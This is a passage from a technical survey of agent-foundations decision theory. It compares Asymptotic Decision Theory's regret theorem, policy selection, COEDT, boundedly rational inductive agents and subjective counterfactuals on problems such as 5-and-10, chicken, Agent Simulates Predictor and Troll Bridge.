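The agents keep using Delusion at a low rate, because if they stopped, its weighted difference would fall to zero and it would pass the test again. They would then return to it, since it predicts 0.9 for going straight against an opponent that swerves 90% of the time. With a tolerance of 0.01 and the continuous filter, both agents use Delusion on about 0.11% of turns and average about 0.809. As the tolerance shrinks, the average approaches 0.81.

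### The regret theorem

With both filters in place, Diffractor proved that the agent has *sublinear regret* relative to the argmax agent for the true embedder. This means that its total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of turns. The condition has the same form as dominance:

limsup_{t→∞} (1/t) × Σ_{i=1}^{t} (E_i(am_E) − U_i) ≤ 0

The theorem holds for an embedder E on the agent's list under these assumptions:

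1. The market learns the real payoff on average. The mean of 𝔼_i(U_i) − U_i over the first t turns goes to 0.
2. The market learns the payoff of E's argmax agent on average. The mean of 𝔼_i(E_i(am_E)) − E_i(am_E) also goes to 0.
3. E's mark on the improved reality filter approaches 1.
4. E's mark on the CDT=EDT filter approaches 1.

Unlike the conjecture, the theorem doesn't require any embedder to be regret-free. Assumption 4 takes over that role, and it concerns only E.

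#### How the proof works

The proof begins with a lemma showing that, in the limit, the agent can split its expected payoff according to which embedder it will use. In ordinary probability theory, an expectation equals the sum, over all cases, of each case's probability times the expectation in that case. A logical inductor's prices on a given day may not satisfy this equation. But the equation's two sides are combinations of shares with provably equal values, so their prices converge to each other by a theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues.

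Suppose now that the market's expected payoff for E's argmax agent exceeds the expected real payoff by more than some fixed ε on infinitely many turns. Consider the embedders to which the market assigns a non-negligible probability of being used by the agent on such a turn. The proof then has three cases.

In one case, an embedder that the market considers likely to be used clearly fails a filter, while E's predicted payoff is well above zero. The failing embedder's product is 0 and E's is positive, so the agent won't use the failing one. A trader can see this from the prices and sell the overpriced shares in "the agent will use this embedder". The trader earns at least a fixed amount on each such turn, so there can be only finitely many of them.

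In another case, some likely embedder clearly fails a filter, but E predicts a payoff near zero. Payoffs are never negative, so the agent can fall short of that prediction by at most the predicted amount, which is no more than ε.

That leaves the turns on which all the likely embedders pass both filters. The proof then goes through these steps, where each sum covers the likely embedders:

- By the lemma, the expected real payoff is about Σ_F P_t(F chosen) × 𝔼_t(U_t | F chosen).
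- By the improved reality filter, this is about Σ_F P_t(F chosen) × 𝔼_t(F_t(ADT_t) | F chosen).
- By the CDT=EDT filter, this is about Σ_F P_t(F chosen) × 𝔼_t(F_t(am_F)).
- By the optimistic choice, each 𝔼_t(F_t(am_F)) in this sum is at least about 𝔼_t(E_t(am_E)), because E passes both filters and the agent would otherwise have preferred it.

The expected real payoff is therefore at least roughly what E's argmax agent would get, which contradicts the assumption that it was lower by ε. By Assumptions 1 and 2, the result also holds for real payoffs.

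Chicken shows where the steps fail without the CDT=EDT filter. The first two sums are 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.729, but the third is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.81, and nothing in the original algorithm makes them equal.

Diffractor noticed that the proof uses only one term of the improved reality filter, the one for turns when the agent uses the embedder being tested. Merging that term with the CDT=EDT filter would give a single filter that directly compares the payoff an embedder predicts with the real payoff on those turns. This filter would be enough for the theorem, but it would ignore the embedder's predictions for turns when the agent uses a different one, and those predictions can also show that an embedder is wrong.

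#### How much the assumptions ask for

Assumption 1 is the mildest. The deductive process reports each payoff by the next turn, so a trader should be able to profit from any lasting error. The natural method is Kelly betting, where a trader stakes a fraction of its current wealth based on the size of its advantage. But a trader inside a logical inductor may not have access to the worst-case value of its holdings, which it needs to calculate how much it can afford to stake. Diffractor suggests changing the market to give each trader this number, which would remove the need for assumption 1.

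Assumption 2 requires more, because the payoff of E's argmax agent is often one the real agent didn't receive. Finding that payoff may take a long computation, so the market may not get it until much later. Diffractor worries about environments whose results come in clusters. For example, a hidden coin toss might set the argmax agent's payoff to 0 or 1 for an entire block of turns, with each block nine times as long as all the turns before it and the result revealed only when the block ends. The market can do no better than predict 0.5, and its average error at the end of every block is at least 0.4. The assumption excludes such cases by requiring the environment to be "nice".

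Assumption 3 looks like the earlier result that the true embedder's gap shrinks to 0. Diffractor says that a similar argument, also using Kelly betting, covers the improved filter when E generates the payoffs. But nobody has shown that the error shrinks faster than the tolerance, so the theorem has to assume that the true embedder survives the agent's tests, which is the hardest point to establish.

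Assumption 4 can fail for an embedder that describes the problem correctly. In chicken, Delusion describes the game correctly, since the agent does play against another ADT agent, but it fails the CDT=EDT filter. Diffractor answers that in the known toy examples, another equally accurate embedder always passes, one where the agent's action also influences the opponent. In chicken, that embedder is Copy. This is an observation about a handful of games, and the agent benefits only if someone has put the other embedder on the list.

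### Does the repaired agent beat LIDT?

A commenter under *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, evidently Demski because he refers to the proof that CDT equals EDT as his own, says he knows of no example where the new agent outperforms LIDT. He had already suspected in *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* that a stricter check would have this effect.

The comment's general argument uses the market's own conditional expectations as an embedder, L, which values each action at what the market expects the agent to get if it takes that action. L's argmax agent reasons as LIDT does. L passes both filters because its values match the market's expectations by definition. Any other embedder that passes must agree with L about the value of the action it ranks highest, and can differ only about other actions. Its highest value therefore can't exceed L's, so choosing optimistically gives no reason to prefer it to L.

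The argument doesn't cover embedders that the agent hardly ever uses, because the weighting lets them predict a higher payoff than L does, as E did in the 5-and-10 example with the rich trader. But once the agent uses such an embedder often enough for the filters to test it, the predicted payoff has to match what the agent gets. In the long run, such an embedder makes the agent try an action occasionally, as forced exploration does in LIDT.

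Working through the earlier problems supports the comment. The figures for the repaired agent and LIDT in this table are not from the literature. They are the average payoffs the two agents approach as the tolerance and the exploration rate shrink to 0. In each problem, the ADT agent's list contains both the embedder where the prediction or the opponent follows the action and the one where it stays fixed.

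| Problem | ADT with the 2018 filter | ADT with both repairs | LIDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken against a copy | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Evil problem aimed at the agent itself | $5.05 | $10 | $10 |
| Agent Simulates Predictor | $999,001 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the evil problem, the embedder that keeps Omega's prediction fixed still makes the plain box look better, though that box is empty when the agent takes it. With a tolerance of 0.01, the repaired agent takes the plain box on about 1% of turns and the shiny box on the rest, averaging about $9.90.

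The opposite happens in Agent Simulates Predictor. Let x be the market's probability that the agent takes only the opaque box. The embedder with the fixed prediction assigns taking both boxes a value of $1,000 plus $1,000,000 × x, which is exactly what the agent gets when it takes both. This embedder passes both filters without error, and in this problem it is the same as L.

The embedder whose prediction follows the action predicts $1,000,000 for taking the opaque box alone. On the turns when the agent does this, it gets an average of $1,000,000 × x. The old filter missed this error because the embedder is too low by the same average amount on the other turns, so the two errors cancel. The improved filter adds the sizes of the errors, and the total is small only when x is close to 0 or 1. When x is close to 1, taking both boxes still looks $1,000 better, so the agent does that and x falls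 until it settles near half the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.01, the agent takes only the opaque box on about 0.5% of turns and averages roughly $6,000.

An embedder that takes whole strategies as input doesn't solve this. It would pass the improved reality filter but fail the CDT=EDT filter for the same reason as before, because it implies a payoff of $1,000,000 when the actual payoff is $1,000,000 × x. The agent keeps the million only if the embedder with the fixed prediction is missing from the list. In that case x approaches 1, so the actual payoff approaches $1,000,000.

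The theorem is compatible with this loss. The embedder with the fixed prediction meets the theorem's assumptions, and that embedder's argmax agent always takes both boxes. The ADT agent falls $1,000 short of that standard on every turn when it takes only the opaque box, so sublinear regret requires it to take both boxes on nearly every turn. In his comment, Demski identifies this as a weakness in the standard itself. He would rather compare ADT with other agents in general, as the original paper tried to do.

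The version of Troll Bridge where the troll reacts only to explicit exploration steps seems to be an exception to his remark about LIDT. LIDT can get stuck there, while the repaired agent, like the original one, crosses if its list contains the embedder that gives 1 for crossing. But that troll targets a clause that only LIDT has, so the example is weak evidence about which agent reasons better.

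### Longer lists

The theorem applies only when the list of embedders is finite and includes the true one. An agent meant to cope with any computable environment would need infinitely many embedders, and choosing optimistically among them can go badly wrong, as in the example of the button that always gives a shock.

A simple version of the penalty that a commenter suggested for complicated embedders would stop the shocks eventually. Suppose a reward is worth 1, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5, and the agent subtracts 0.05 × log₂ n from the value of the embedder that predicts n shocks before the rewards begin. At n = 1,024 the penalty reaches 0.5, so the agent gives up after about a thousand shocks. The same penalty would also make it give up on a button whose rewards really did begin after two thousand. (These figures are only an illustration, and nobody has worked out a penalty for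 ADT.)

Diffractor considered a different approach, in which the list is finite on every turn but grows over time. The hope was that for every sufficiently nice computable environment, an agent with a slowly growing list would eventually learn to act on the right embedder. There are four obstacles to this.

The lemma fails because it relies on combinations of shares whose total size stays below a fixed limit. The combination in the proof includes shares for each embedder, so its total size grows with the list.

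*The trader's total profit may stay bounded.* The trader who bets against failing embedders earns an amount proportional to one over the length of the list. If the list gains an embedder every turn and the opportunity comes only on turns 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the profits shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and their total never exceeds 2. A logical inductor can allow that forever. Diffractor suspects that proving the *total* probability of all the failing embedders must go to zero could solve this problem.

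Each embedder that passes may still be off by as much as the tolerance, and the proof adds these errors together. A hundred embedders with a tolerance of 0.01 each could produce a combined error of 1, which is the entire range of possible payoffs. If the list gains one embedder per turn, the tolerances have to shrink faster than 1/t.

*The true embedder may not pass.* Diffractor regards this as the largest obstacle. It exists for finite lists too, but a growing list makes it worse, because the tolerances must shrink quickly to overcome the previous obstacle and slowly for the true embedder to pass. If the true embedder's error falls like 1/√t, the tolerance must shrink more slowly than that, so the list must grow more slowly than √t, which is 1,000 at turn one million. If the error shrinks more slowly than any computable rate, there may be no computable schedule for adding embedders. Diffractor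 adds that a growing list might also undermine the proof that the error goes to zero, and admits to not having checked that proof very carefully for the finite case.

### One choice at a time

ADT optimises each choice on its own, even when its list of embedders is short and contains the right one. Diffractor counts this among the theory's main defects, because an agent in a general environment has to plan sequences of choices. Suppose an agent can earn 0.5 today by working or 0.4 by studying, and studying today would raise every later payoff to 1. The embedder for today's turn returns only today's payoff, so its argmax agent works today and does the same tomorrow.

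The regret theorem doesn't count the loss, because it compares the agent with an argmax agent that faces the same series of turns and also considers each one separately. Both work every day, so the regret is zero. The theorem also doesn't count the loss from irreversible disasters. A choice that gives high utility today and ruins every turn after it would count in the agent's favour that day, and on later turns the theorem would compare the agent only with what an argmax agent could achieve after the damage.

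## How do other proposals fare on the same problems?

An ADT agent's performance is limited by its list of embedders, which someone has to write. Researchers have proposed other ways to work out what an untaken action would lead to, and one way to choose an action without working that out.

### An early market in place of the embedder

Policy selection, which Demski proposed in December 2017, gets its predictions from an earlier state of the agent's own market. On turn n the agent has time to run the market for n days. It first looks at the prices from a much earlier day, f(n), which could be log n, and uses them to choose a policy. A policy is a program that reads the prices from day n and outputs an action. With m = f(n), the rule is

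best_n = the policy p on the list with the highest 𝔼_m(U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p)

The formula refers to an unspecified turn x because on day m the market may not yet trade sentences about a number as large as n. The policy can look up the true n later. The agent occasionally picks a policy at random instead, so that the conditional expectations stay meaningful.

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski claims that policy selection recovers what ADT was meant to achieve, with the early market acting as the embedding function. In Agent Simulates Predictor, for example, the prices on day m don't yet reflect what the predictor will do, so a policy of taking only the opaque box goes together with a full box, and taking both goes together with an empty one. By day n the prediction is known, so the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes looks free, as it always does under LIDT.

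The agent has to choose its policy early enough for the predictor to repeat the selection and respond to the policy it finds. If the predictor runs its market for g(n) days, fewer than n, it can do this when the agent chooses on a day f(n) well below g(n). On turn one million, for example, an agent with f(n) = log₂ n chooses its policy on day 20, and a predictor that stops on day 1,000 can repeat that selection. The agent may even earn slightly more by sometimes taking both boxes. If the predictor fills the box whenever it expects the agent to take only that box with a probability of at least 95%, the best policy takes both boxes just under 5% of the time, for an average of about $1,000,050.

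Demski nevertheless calls the method "just a dirty trick", because it gives no rule for choosing f. The two-stage fix for counterfactual mugging has the same problem. In some problems there may be no good moment to choose the policy. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It should choose its policy before it knows that it exists, but if its axioms already describe it, it knows that it exists from the start.

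Richard Ngo asked whether an even earlier market, on day f(f(n)), could decide how to use the market on day f(n). Martín Soto replied that extra stages protect the agent from learning too much but give more of the decision to a market with very little information. He argued that no general solution exists, because it would require knowing in advance which information to ignore. Demski proposed following human intuitions about what to ignore.

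*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* also argues that a decision problem has no single correct function from choices to payoffs, because each stage of the market gives a different one. ADT's theorems, however, assume a true embedder. If Demski is right, the two embedders for Agent Simulates Predictor describe the same problem, the first (where the prediction follows the strategy) with less information and the second (where the prediction is fixed) with more.

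Policy selection also works better with a growing list. If the list of policies grows too fast, most of the estimates are bad, and the policy with the highest estimate is usually one the market has overpriced. A trader can profit by betting against all the policies with estimates near the top, provided the list grows slowly enough for the trader to find them in time. Demski expects some rate of growth to work but didn't calculate one.

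He left the game theory mostly open. In the prisoner's dilemma, he thought two such agents might plausibly end up playing NicerBot, which cooperates slightly more often than it expects the other player to. He also expected play to resemble correlated equilibria, where the players' moves can depend on shared signals, more than Nash equilibria, where each player chooses independently. He added that results would probably change a great deal if two players used different functions f. A calculation that isn't in his post suggests how, using chicken with the earlier payoffs and the policies "always swerve", "always go straight" and "swerve 90% of the time". Two copies with the same f always select the same policy, even when they explore, so the early market values going straight at 0 and the random policy at 0.81, and they choose the random policy. If one player instead chooses on day 20 and the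 other on day 1,000, the second can predict the first one's policy and will swerve if the first goes straight. If the first player's market predicts this, that player goes straight and gets 1. Each player therefore gains by deciding before the other, even though this means using a less informed market.

On Troll Bridge, Demski had only the unchecked proof sketch that an agent using policy selection stops crossing the bridge. Paul Christiano doubted this and suggested examining a market in which a trader with 90% of the initial money wants to cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to certainty whenever a proof appears, a proof that crossing is bad would bankrupt this trader at once. A few months later, Diffractor proposed a modified market in which a rich trader can survive such a proof.

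### Conditional probabilities without exploration

Policy selection relies on random exploration because it still conditions on the agent's choice. Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018) presents a theory, COEDT, that also conditions on the choice but without random exploration. The agent uses a black box called a conditional oracle. It names two conditional probabilities, and the oracle returns which is larger. In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent asks whether it is more likely to win given that it takes the ten or given that it takes the five.

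The answer changes what the agent does, and therefore the probabilities it asked about. Taylor handles this with a probability distribution over oracles. She calls the distribution reflective if its answers are correct about itself. That condition alone would permit an agent that always takes the five, because any answer counts as correct when a question is conditional on an event with probability zero. So she considers distributions that give every possible oracle some probability. Under any of them the agent sometimes takes each bill, and the conditional probability of winning is 1 for the ten and 0 for the five, so only one answer is correct. A reflective distribution must also be a limit of such cases (or a mixture of such limits), so it gives the same answer. Taylor proved that reflective distributions always exist and that the agent takes the ten under every one of them.

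The agent therefore never has to take the five to learn about it. The theory only involves nearby hypothetical situations in which the agent would occasionally have taken it. Taylor compares this to trembling-hand equilibrium, a game theory concept in which a strategy must remain sensible when players make very rare mistakes. By contrast, ADT's optimism, which she classes as a type of exploration, sometimes leads the agent to actually act on wrong embedders.

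Taylor later found a problem with the version for three or more actions, which she describes in a comment under *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. That version splits the agent into a chain of agents that each make a two-way choice. Suppose the first can take a payoff of 0 or pass control to the second, which can take 0.5 or 1. In one stable state, the second agent takes 0.5 because, in the nearby situations that define this state, the first agent is more likely to take 0 when the second chooses 1. The first agent's threat to take 0 is irrational and has probability zero, but it still decides the outcome. Taylor called the flaw serious for sequences of decisions and for games with a shared payoff, and suggested a different kind of query as a fix.

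In chicken, if two COEDT agents each sometimes swerve and sometimes go straight, each agent's expected payoff conditional on swerving must equal its expected payoff conditional on going straight. Swerving yields 0.8 whatever the other driver does, so they average 0.8, just short of the 0.81 available to copies that swerve 90% of the time. It can also be stable for one driver to always swerve and the other to always go straight. Taylor listed Troll Bridge as an open question, along with whether the method can be combined with logical inductors. Until it can, COEDT describes correct answers but not how an agent would compute or learn them.

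### Promises and payments

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses no account of untaken actions. In its setting, the only payoff that exists on a turn is the one the agent receives. On each turn, the agent chooses an option and estimates its payoff. A *hypothesis* likewise recommends an option on each turn and promises a payoff between 0 and 1.

The agent *rejects* a hypothesis on a turn when the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. It *tests* the hypothesis by taking the recommended option. The hypothesis's *record* is the sum, over all its tests, of the payoff received minus the payoff promised. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, satisfies two conditions:

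- In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average payoff.
- For every hypothesis in some class, such as all those computable within a given time, the agent either rejects it only finitely often or has a record for it that falls towards minus infinity over the turns on which the agent rejects it.

An agent may keep rejecting a high promise only if its tests keep showing that the promise is false. In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose the five is worth 0.4, the ten is worth 0.8, and one hypothesis is "take the ten and get 0.8". An agent that always took the five would have an average estimate of at most 0.4, so it would reject this hypothesis again and again. But taking the ten does yield 0.8, so the hypothesis's record can never fall below zero. The agent must therefore stop rejecting it by raising its own estimate to at least 0.8, and the first condition then requires it to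 earn that much.

#### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction on every turn. Each hypothesis bids the payoff it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the payoff. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) on turn n for hypothesis number i. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so none is shut out for good, but the combined allowance per turn shrinks to zero. Hypotheses must pay for their overestimates out of this money, so the average overestimate shrinks too.

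A small example, not from the paper, has two bidders. Bidder 1 recommends taking the ten and predicts a reward of 0.8, while bidder 2 recommends taking the five and predicts a reward of 1. Bidder 1 always earns back its bid. Bidder 2 must save more than 0.8 before it can win, which takes until about turn 15. It then pays roughly 0.81, receives 0.4 and has to save again. Each wait is about five times as long as the last, so the agent takes the five only about seven times in the first million turns.

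The ADT agent with a tolerance of 1/√t took the five about 3,300 times over the same period. A designer could make ADT's tolerance shrink faster, but the correct embedder might then fail the filter. An honest hypothesis in the auction doesn't face this risk, because it doesn't lose money when others are tested.

The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, the same amount isn't enough. If it were, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a payoff of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis forever without testing it.

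#### What is left of optimism

Like ADT, the auction follows the most attractive prediction that experience hasn't yet discredited. But each hypothesis in the auction makes one prediction about one option, and if the agent acts on it, the payoff shows whether the prediction was right. An embedder in ADT assigns a payoff to every action, including those the agent never takes, so two embedders can agree on the payoffs of all the actions the agent takes and still compete.

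This removes the error that makes ADT do so badly in the evil problem. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss a similar choice, in which one option gives 0.5 and the other gives 1 if the agent's program picks the first option, and 0 otherwise. An argmax agent that holds the prediction fixed would expect 0.5 from either option when the market gives them even odds. It would take each one half the time and average 0.25. A BRIA ignores the 1 that the second option would have given and learns to take the first on nearly every turn, because the first always gives the promised 0.5, while any higher promise for the second fails whenever the agent tests it.

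The general theorem applies when some option guarantees a payoff of at least L_t on each turn t, and hypotheses can efficiently identify that option and compute L_t. The agent's average payoff is then at least the average of L_t in the limit. The list of hypotheses can be infinite and doesn't have to include a true hypothesis about the whole environment. In Diffractor's example of the button that gives a shock every time, countless hypotheses predict that the rewards will start with the next press. If leaving the button alone reliably yields 0.5, the theorem still guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.5 in the limit.

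A related theorem covers payoffs that are fixed but too hard to predict. If one option pays a far-off binary digit of π and no efficient method can predict such digits, the agent learns to value that option at 0.5 and to take a sure payment instead whenever the payment is more than 0.5.

#### Predictors and other players

By the same theorem, a BRIA learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem with an accurate predictor, since "take one box and get the million" is a promise that holds. Oesterheld and colleagues also use a version of the problem to explain why they reject low regret as a standard of rationality. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays 0.25 + 0.5p and option 2 pays 0.25 + 0.75p. An agent that always takes option 1 gets 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because option 2 would have paid 1. An agent that always takes option 2 has no regret but gets only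 0.25. The theorem for the repaired ADT agent also bounds a kind of regret, and it has the same drawback in Agent Simulates Predictor.

We can infer from the guarantee theorem that BRIAs have that problem too. Suppose the hypotheses have enough time to compute the predictor's probability P_t. One of them can then promise exactly $1,000 + $1,000,000 × P_t for taking both boxes (scaled to fit between 0 and 1). This promise always holds, so the agent's average reward must match it, which requires taking both boxes on nearly every turn. A predictor that learns this leaves the opaque box nearly empty. The argument fails if no hypothesis can compute the prediction, and the paper doesn't cover that case.

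In chicken, swerving guarantees 0.8, so each BRIA averages at least 0.8 in the limit, compared with 0.729 for two ADT agents with the 2018 filter. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that for any joint pattern of play that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves with a fixed move, some pair of BRIAs converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. For instance, two BRIAs could nearly always take turns going straight and average close to 0.9, and two others could learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an arbitrary pair of BRIAs will reach these outcomes.

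The paper doesn't discuss Troll Bridge. If the troll reacts only to inconsistent axioms and the axioms are consistent, crossing always earns the full reward, so the guarantee theorem implies that a BRIA learns to cross. Proofs of disaster may lead other hypotheses to recommend staying, but the agent must still run the tests. A troll that punishes rare crossings is more dangerous, because the first few tests would all end in explosions and bankrupt the hypothesis that recommended them.

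### Beliefs about what would have happened

Demski's 2021 proposal, by contrast, keeps beliefs about untaken actions but gives up the search for the objectively correct ones. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* compares this to probability theory, which only requires people's beliefs about the weather to be consistent, without determining what they are. C(A|B) means "A would be true if B were true", and the basic requirement is that if C(A|B) and B are both true, then A is true. A belief about what would happen if the agent crossed the bridge can therefore turn out false when the agent crosses.

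ADT's reality filter imposes a weaker form of this requirement, because it compares only expected payoffs. In Demski's theory, the agent's starting beliefs take the place of the list of embedders.

#### Crossing the bridge

The *Troll Bridge* argument depends on the agent staying off the bridge if it proves that crossing is bad, unless its reasoning has gone wrong. Demski blocks this step because the basic requirement doesn't force counterfactual expectations to follow such proofs. If the agent proved that crossing leads to −10, its conditional expectation for crossing would be terrible, but its counterfactual expectation could still be +10. The agent would then cross because crossing looked good. The troll doesn't object to that reason, so the bridge would hold and the agent would get 10.

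The existence of the proof therefore doesn't make its conclusion true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. If no proof of disaster appears, the conditional expectation can stay at +10 as well. The two kinds of expectation agree in reality and differ only under the supposition that such a proof exists.

Demski wants an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations to agree in reality because of a betting argument. He claims that if they differ, someone can offer the agent bets that it will accept and that together lose it money whatever happens. The filter in *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* requires a similar agreement, but only for embedders that the agent uses often.

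#### Why one requirement is not enough

With only the basic requirement, the agent can fail to learn in Newcomb's problem. In Demski's version, the small box holds $1, the big box holds up to $10, and the predictor is perfect. Some traders hold the prediction fixed, so they expect taking both boxes to earn $1 more than taking only the big one. Others expect $10 from taking only the big box and $1 from taking both, as in the embedder where the prediction follows the strategy.

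Suppose the agent takes one box and gets $10. If the traders who hold the prediction fixed have most of the money, the market will price the payoff from taking two boxes at about $11. Nobody observes that payoff, so the price can stay there forever, and anyone who bet on $1 has probably lost the money for good. An ordinary conditional bet would have been refunded. Such refunds let a rich trader mislead LIDT in the 5-and-10 problem, but here they would protect the traders who are right about what taking two boxes actually pays.

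Demski therefore wants further constraints that make counterfactual expectations approach conditional ones as the agent learns, without forcing them to be equal at every moment. One candidate is a new kind of bet that is refunded when its condition is false but whose price doesn't automatically follow from proofs. He, Garrabrant and Eisenstat tried to reconstruct such a bet for logical inductors but didn't quickly succeed. Demski says he has no concrete construction.

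There is also no theorem about what such an agent learns. In the version with only the basic requirement, the agent tries an action when the information seems worth the short-term loss, so it needn't press a button it believes would destroy the world. Demski expects that a learning theorem for this version would have to exclude Newcomb-like problems, as he says ADT also had to. He leaves the game of chicken to a future theory of several agents, and counterfactual mugging to a theory of agents that can ignore what they have learned.

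In the discussion of the post, Vanessa Kosoy raised infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alex Appel. Demski thought its agents might well cross the bridge by discarding every hypothesis that fails there. But he doubted that this would explain which reasoning is correct, since these agents don't have to assign probability 1 to whatever they can prove. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with a logical version of the theory and said she didn't know what the result would be.

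### The four problems compared

In the table below, "argued" covers informal arguments, unchecked proof sketches and calculations. The ADT rows assume the list contains both the embedder in which the prediction or the opponent follows the agent's action and the one in which it stays fixed.

| Proposal | 5-and-10 problem | Agent Simulates Predictor | Chicken | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADT, 2018 filter | Argued: takes the ten if the correct embedder passes | Argued: $999,001 | Argued: 0.729 against a copy | Argued: crosses if the troll punishes only explicit exploration steps |
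| ADT, both repairs | Proved, if the regret theorem's assumptions hold: takes the ten | Argued: $1,000 | Argued: 0.81 against a copy | Argued: same as above |
| Policy selection | Argued: takes the ten | Argued: takes only the opaque box if it chooses its policy early enough | Argued: 0.81 against a copy; otherwise unknown | Argued: stops crossing |
| COEDT | Proved: takes the ten | Unknown | Argued: several stable outcomes, including an average of 0.8 each | Unknown |
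| BRIA | Proved: takes the ten | Argued: takes both boxes if hypotheses can compute the prediction | Proved: at least 0.8 | Argued: crosses if the troll reacts only to inconsistency and the axioms are consistent |
| Subjective counterfactuals | Unknown: no learning theorem | Unknown | Unknown | Argued: crosses |
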